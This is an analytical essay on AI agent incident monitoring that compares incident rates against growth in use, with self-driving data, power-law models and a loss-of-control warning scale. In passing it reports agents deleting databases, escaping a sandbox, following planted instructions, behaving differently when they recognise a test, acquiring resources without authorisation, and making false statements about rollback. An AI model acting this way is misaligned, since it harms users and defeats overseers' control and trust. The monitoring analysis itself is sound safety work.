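Like the hacking tests, a simulated release measures only how an agent behaves once it meets a hazard, so a model with an unchanged score could still cause more incidents if people trust it with riskier work. Newer models may also recognise the simulation, as Anthropic's did, and behave differently in it. Even so, OpenAI's simulated release of GPT-5.6 Sol correctly showed an increase in unwanted coding actions.

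A fixed test also becomes less useful over time. Once a model passes all 160 runs, its failure rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, and a later model could be several times worse without failing any runs. Developers may also train on the test tasks, deliberately or not, which improves the score without making the agent safer on similar tasks. Adding harder tasks helps with both problems, but the results can't be compared with those of older models unless the developer keeps the original tasks as a separate set or reruns the older models on the new ones.

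## Is a rising rate or rising use the more informative warning?

A company with good logs can see both how much its agents do and how often they go wrong. The two often move in opposite directions, so the company has to decide which change to worry about.

### The case for watching use

If use grows g-fold, the incident rate has to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/g to keep the number of incidents level. That is a 50% fall when use doubles and a 90% fall when use grows tenfold.

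The crash rate of self-driving cars has fallen, but not fast enough to offset their growing use. Companies in the United States must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety regulator, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4, a drop of a little over 40%. The rate would have had to fall by about 70% to keep the number of crashes level.

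The team extrapolated the 2025 mileage from Waymo's total by assuming that Waymo, the largest operator, drives about 59% of the industry's miles, the average of two estimates (49% and 68%). The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles with the lower estimate and about 7.5 with the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the cars probably did become safer per mile, even though crashes almost doubled.

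Abraham and colleagues interpret California's self-driving record the same way, because companies drove roughly a hundred times as many miles at the end of the period as at the start.

Rising use can also give a warning before anything has gone wrong. A cloud provider could, for example, count how many agents hold a token that can delete a live database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) offers some support for this. It recreated reported agent incidents as tests, each paired with a control that differed only in the hazard. Differences in environment and task between the recreated incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often agents did harm, while differences between models explained 2%. If a dangerous setup leads most agents to do harm, the number of such setups is a reasonable forecast of future incidents.

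Finally, usage figures come from logs, so news coverage of a deletion doesn't inflate them. Mostly companies have this advantage, since outsiders have to rely on proxies for usage.

### The case for watching the rate

A rising incident rate is the more informative warning in the short term, but growth in use is a better guide to the total number of incidents over the long run. Forecasters already expect agent use to grow, so they learn little from another month of growth. Suppose use grows by 8% a month, give or take 2 percentage points, and each new release changes the incident rate by up to 30% in either direction. Almost all the uncertainty about next month's incidents then comes from the rate. Over two years, though, use would grow more than sixfold, which would affect the number of incidents far more than a 30% change in the rate.

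The example assumes smooth growth, but growth is often uneven, as the fivefold growth in Codex users showed. A risky kind of use, such as letting agents make payments, can also grow unexpectedly even when total use grows as expected.

A rate that changes within one kind of work is more specific evidence, because it points to a new failure, a new capability or a new permission. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the weakness that OpenAI's models exploited in its sandbox this summer was not new, and earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A record of attempts and successes at that obstacle could have shown that a newer model would get through, which the number of test runs could not.

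Growth in customers' use would also have been a poor guide to the most alarming cases of the past year. Of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, only one happened in deployment. Twelve happened in evaluations, six in internal tests and three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services. The reports on these cases leave out how many forbidden attempts came before the successful one and how many a safeguard blocked, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the rate either.

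If the model explains only 2% of the variation, as in the replication study, a rise in the rate is more likely to come from new permissions or new tasks than from a worse model. But I would not rely on the 2%.

The 2% is probably too low for ordinary work, because the study chose situations in which agents had already failed. In the sessions it used to test possible fixes, all five models caused harm 85% to 98% of the time, which leaves little room for them to differ. When the researchers removed the pressure from the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's harm rate fell to 16%, and the two GPT models improved more than the others, so models may differ more under less pressure.

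The clear drawback of the incident rate is that even a good monitoring rule can take months to detect a doubling, while a company can see growth in use the same day.

### Four labels for two trends

Mengesha and colleagues use both signals. They estimate total harm (H) and exposure (E) in two periods, divide H by E to get harm per unit of exposure, and assign a label based on the direction of the two trends.

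| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted measures |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: monitor closely | Receding: continue the current strategy |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", covers cases in which the evidence can't settle one of the trends.

Because the estimates are rough, the analyst gives each of them an uncertainty factor, u. A factor of 2 means that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate with 95% probability. A simulation then draws many possible values for each of the four quantities (harm and exposure in each period) from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and labels every draw. The two trends in each draw are

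exposure trend = ln(E₂/E₁)

trend in harm per exposure = ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁)

If either trend lies within 0.05 of zero, a change of about 5%, the simulation treats it as flat and the draw as unclassifiable.

The last step reduces the weight of the four labels when the direction of a trend is in doubt. For each trend, the simulation takes the difference between the chance that it is rising and the chance that it is falling. It then multiplies the two differences. For chatbots and self-harm, the team used a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With the team's rounded estimates, harm per conversation fell in about 82.3% of draws and rose in 13.6%, a difference of 68.7 points. Exposure rose in nearly every draw. The four labels therefore share 68.7% of the total weight. "Mitigating" gets about 59 of those 68.7 points, close to the published 58.6%.

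That 58.6% is easy to misread. Under the model's own assumptions, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 84%. The adjustment counts some of the same doubt twice, first in the split between labels and again as "unclassifiable".

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses. An error in the number of conversations would affect both figures and cancel out of the rate, but the independent draws add it to the rate's uncertainty.

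A more serious problem is that the labels themselves don't account for total harm. The table shows what happens when the estimates are exact.

| Change in use | Change in harm per use | Change in total harm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise | Halves | Fivefold rise | Mitigating |
| Tenfold rise | None | Tenfold rise | Unclassifiable |
| Up 20% | Up 20% | Up 44% | Escalating |
| Halves | Up 50% | Down 25% | Concentrating |

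The largest increase in harm gets no label, because the simulation treats a flat rate as unclassifiable. (This is inconsistent with the paper's written definition of "mitigating", which allows a flat rate.) Rising use is the better warning when risk is steady and use is growing fast, but the scheme has no category for that situation.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that harm can be large and growing even when the trend is labeled "mitigating", and they advise readers to look at the estimates alongside the label. Readers may not do so if they get the results from a dashboard, where a label is most likely to appear alone. Of the 44 professionals in the paper's survey, 42 said they would use results from a dashboard if they could trust them.

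This is easy to fix because the simulation already calculates the trend in total harm. On a logarithmic scale, that trend is the sum of the trends in use and rate, so tenfold use and a halved rate give 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61, the logarithm of 5, meaning total harm rises fivefold. Splitting "mitigating" into "safer, with less total harm" and "safer, with more total harm" would put both the self-driving and the chatbot cases in the second group.

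The scheme compares only two periods, so it would miss a spike that began and ended within one of them. It also handles attacks badly, since nobody knows how many attempts failed. It could not classify either AI-assisted cyberattacks on banks or deepfake investment scams.

### When the rate depends on use

More use of AI agents can make each task more or less dangerous, so the incident rate may depend on use. The discussion so far has treated the two as separate.

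Road researchers have studied this for cyclists and pedestrians. Rune Elvik of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics describes "safety in numbers" as a pattern in which accidents grow less than proportionally to traffic, so that doubling the traffic brings less than twice the accidents. Elvik (2013), in *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist*, also discusses a less-used counterpart, hazard in numbers. Researchers measure the effect by fitting accidents to a power of traffic volume. For agents, the simplest version would be

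H = a × E^b

where a is a constant and b is the exponent. If b is 1, incidents grow in step with use and the rate stays the same. If b is below 1, the rate falls as use grows, and if b is above 1, it rises. Suppose an agent had 20 incidents before its use grew tenfold.

| Incidents afterwards | Exponent | Change in the rate | Effect of halving use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4 | Falls by 75% | 24% fewer incidents |
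| 200 | 1 | None | 50% fewer incidents |
| 400 | 1.3 | Doubles | 59% fewer incidents |

The last column assumes that the pattern also holds in reverse. If it does, limiting use is much more effective when the exponent is high.

The exponent can be very low on roads. *Safety-in-numbers*, a study of 239 pedestrian crossings in and around Oslo, estimated exponents of 0.12 for cyclists and 0.05 for motor vehicles. Doubling the number of cyclists at a crossing would go with only about 9% more accidents.

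Something similar may happen with agents, because as more people use a product, its developer sees more mistakes and can fix them, and other companies learn to expect agents on their systems. Railway, for example, extended its delay on deletions only after an agent had emptied a customer's database.

Other mechanisms would push the exponent above 1. More users attract more attackers, and the instructions they plant make the average task more dangerous. Across all of Lia and Dipta's test runs, agents fell for planted text in 20.4% of runs in which they read it and 0.2% of runs in which they didn't. If the share of tasks with such text grew from 1% to 5%, the failure rate would triple from about 0.4% to 1.2%, even if the agents and their work stayed the same.

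Agents also affect each other. Ten agents that share a channel form 45 possible pairs, and 100 agents form 4,950. Suppose agents working alone cause one incident per million tasks, and interactions add 0.01 × E² incidents, where E is the number of tasks in millions. At 10 million tasks there are 11 incidents, at 100 million there are 200, and at a billion there are 11,000. The first tenfold increase in tasks multiplies incidents by about 18, and the second by 55. A company that had seen only the early figures would have concluded that the rate was stable.

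The exponent can therefore serve as a warning in its own right. Abraham and colleagues come close to this idea with their phase of "rapid expansion", which they define as incident rates rising faster than deployment. However, they use raw counts to place self-driving cars in that phase in February 2025, and they attribute this to growing deployment, which should not be enough under their definition.

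Estimating the exponent that relates incidents to use precisely takes a lot of data. If use grows tenfold and incidents rise from 20 to 400, the estimate is 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 1.5. If use doubles and incidents rise from 20 to 49, the estimate is about the same, but the interval runs from 0.5 to 2.0, which is too wide to show whether incidents are growing more slowly or faster than use.

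Changes in reporting also distort the exponent. If the share of incidents that people report doubles while use grows tenfold, the estimated exponent will be 0.3 too high. Random errors in the usage figures push the estimate towards zero, which makes growth look safer than it is.

Road research also suggests caution about applying one exponent everywhere. According to Elvik, all the studies he reviewed with a colleague in 2017 were cross-sectional, comparing places with more and less traffic at one time. In *Contextualising Safety in Numbers*, Aldred, Goel and colleagues (2017) noted that there was little evidence on whether the effect also holds as cycling grows in one place, which is the question that matters for agents. They examined this using three censuses and 202 British local authorities. An agent company could copy that design by following many customers for several years.

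Elvik (2017) also found a stronger effect where there are few cyclists or pedestrians than where there are many, so an exponent estimated in a product's early days may not hold as use grows. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* adds that researchers understand the mechanisms too poorly to call the relationship causal.

### Failures that come together, and failures that get bigger

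Agents with the same average incident rate can pose very different risks. Suppose one agent causes an average of ten incidents a month, from tasks that go wrong independently of each other. A second agent normally causes none, but each month there is a 1% chance that its developer releases a faulty update, which causes 1,000 incidents at once. The second agent also averages ten incidents a month, but it has a 79% chance of causing none in two years.

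Copies of one model are more like the second agent than the first because they share the same weaknesses. Their tasks are therefore not independent trials, so a clean record over many millions of tasks shows much less than the rule of three implies. Neither the rate nor its trend would warn of the faulty update. The possible damage depends on how many customers run the same version at once, which is a measure of use.

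Using models from several suppliers may help less than it seems. In the replication study, models from different developers failed in the same situations, and agents took most of the harmful steps to complete the user's task, without recognising the hazard. Written rules and safe alternatives barely lowered the harm when the task did not mention them. A company that copies one badly designed deployment process across 500 teams therefore has the same weakness in every team, whichever models they use.

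Many small harms with one cause can also escape notice because officials judge each one separately. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 sexualised deepfake images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but the millions of images together would score 4 or 5. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents up, whereas the EU's DORA rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

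Incidents can also become more severe while their rate falls, because people give more reliable agents more authority, and the remaining mistakes can then do more damage.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents costing $10,000 | 999 | 495 |
| Incidents costing $10 million | 1 | 5 |
| All incidents | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total loss | $20 million | $55 million |

The incident rate halved while losses almost tripled. A separate rate for large incidents would show the rise, but not convincingly, because an increase from one large incident to five could easily be chance.

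### Warning by kind of behaviour

For the most serious harms, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a method that doesn't need rates. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted it from the "indications and warning" systems that intelligence agencies built during the Cold War to detect preparations for an attack. An analyst first lists the things to watch for, called indicators. An indication is documented evidence that one of them has occurred.

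They list seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour over time

The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indications |
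| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in live use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several live incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread live incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and corrective measures don't work |

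In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology rated the Hugging Face breach, the breaches by Claude models and the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute as Level 2 on the scale. It chose that level because of the kind of behaviour, above all unauthorised acquisition of resources, and because the behaviour had reached real systems. It did not take the number of test runs into account.

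This method has an advantage over a rate because a single break-in is enough to raise the alarm and nobody has to agree on a denominator first. It also uses failures in tests, which public counts of harm leave out.

However, the judgement is harder to reproduce than a rate. The institute found three indicators (unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation) in the AI Security Institute's most serious case, and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. Level 2 is defensible because the agent was in a test and caused no known harm, but it is unclear from the scale whether a case must meet all the criteria or only one.

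Inferring motives from single cases is also risky. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat the Replit agent's false statements about rollback as a form of self-preservation, meant to prevent intervention. But a model that simply generated a wrong answer would have left much the same record.

The warning levels also depend on use, because words such as "isolated", "several" and "widespread" describe counts, and counts grow with use. An agent that shows some behaviour once in 100 million tasks will show it 100 times in 10 billion. The warning level could rise from 2 to 4 without any change in the agents, or even if the rate had halved.

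The method is more useful with a count of the conditions behind each indication. The institute found that the summer's incidents had three conditions in common: the developers' safety filters were at least partly off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute also reported that agents went out of bounds when they faced tasks they couldn't solve, or believed they couldn't. Developers could use the number of runs that combined these conditions as the denominator, and they could also reduce that number directly.

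### Matching the response to the signal

Rising use is the better warning for people planning for total harm, and for known hazards they can count. A rising rate within one kind of work is the better warning of a new hazard, if there are enough incidents to measure it. Neither warns early enough of rare and severe events, so a single case has to be enough to start an investigation.

A suitable response also depends on who controls the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues suggest limiting deployment when exposure drives the harm, but Abraham and colleagues found that such limits need somebody who can apply them. Uber stopped its self-driving tests immediately after a fatal crash in 2018, whereas nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. The developer of a commercial agent can restrict it within hours. For an open-source agent like OpenClaw, it is more practical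 to act through the cloud providers and payment companies it connects to.

| Signal | What to check first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Use grows and the rate stays level in each kind of work | Whether total harm is still within what users and insurers can absorb | Expand backups, recovery staff and cover in step with use, and slow access if they can't keep up |
| The rate falls but total harm rises | Whether the fall comes from safer agents or from more low-risk work | Keep the safeguards and plan for the higher total |
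| The overall rate rises, but not within any kind of work | Whether agents have moved to riskier work | Tighten permissions for that work |
| The rate rises in one kind of work after a release | The old version's rate over the same period | Stop the rollout and find the failure |
| The rate rises in one kind of work without a release | New permissions, new attacks, or better logging and reporting | Fix the environment, or correct the figures if only reporting has changed |
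| Incidents grow faster than use | Whether reporting improved, and whether agents interact or attract attackers | Limit use until the cause is clear, because this may lower the rate as well |
| Many incidents share one cause | How many other deployments have the same weakness | Treat them as one event, fix every copy, and stagger future updates |
| Incidents become rarer but larger | What a single agent can reach | Limit access and spending per agent, and delay irreversible actions |
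| A severe behaviour appears for the first time | The logs, and how many runs had the same conditions | Investigate at once and remove those conditions, without waiting for a rate |
| Exposure is unknown, or the estimates span a factor of more than 100 | Which company holds the missing figures | Make no claim about the rate, and ask for the usage data |
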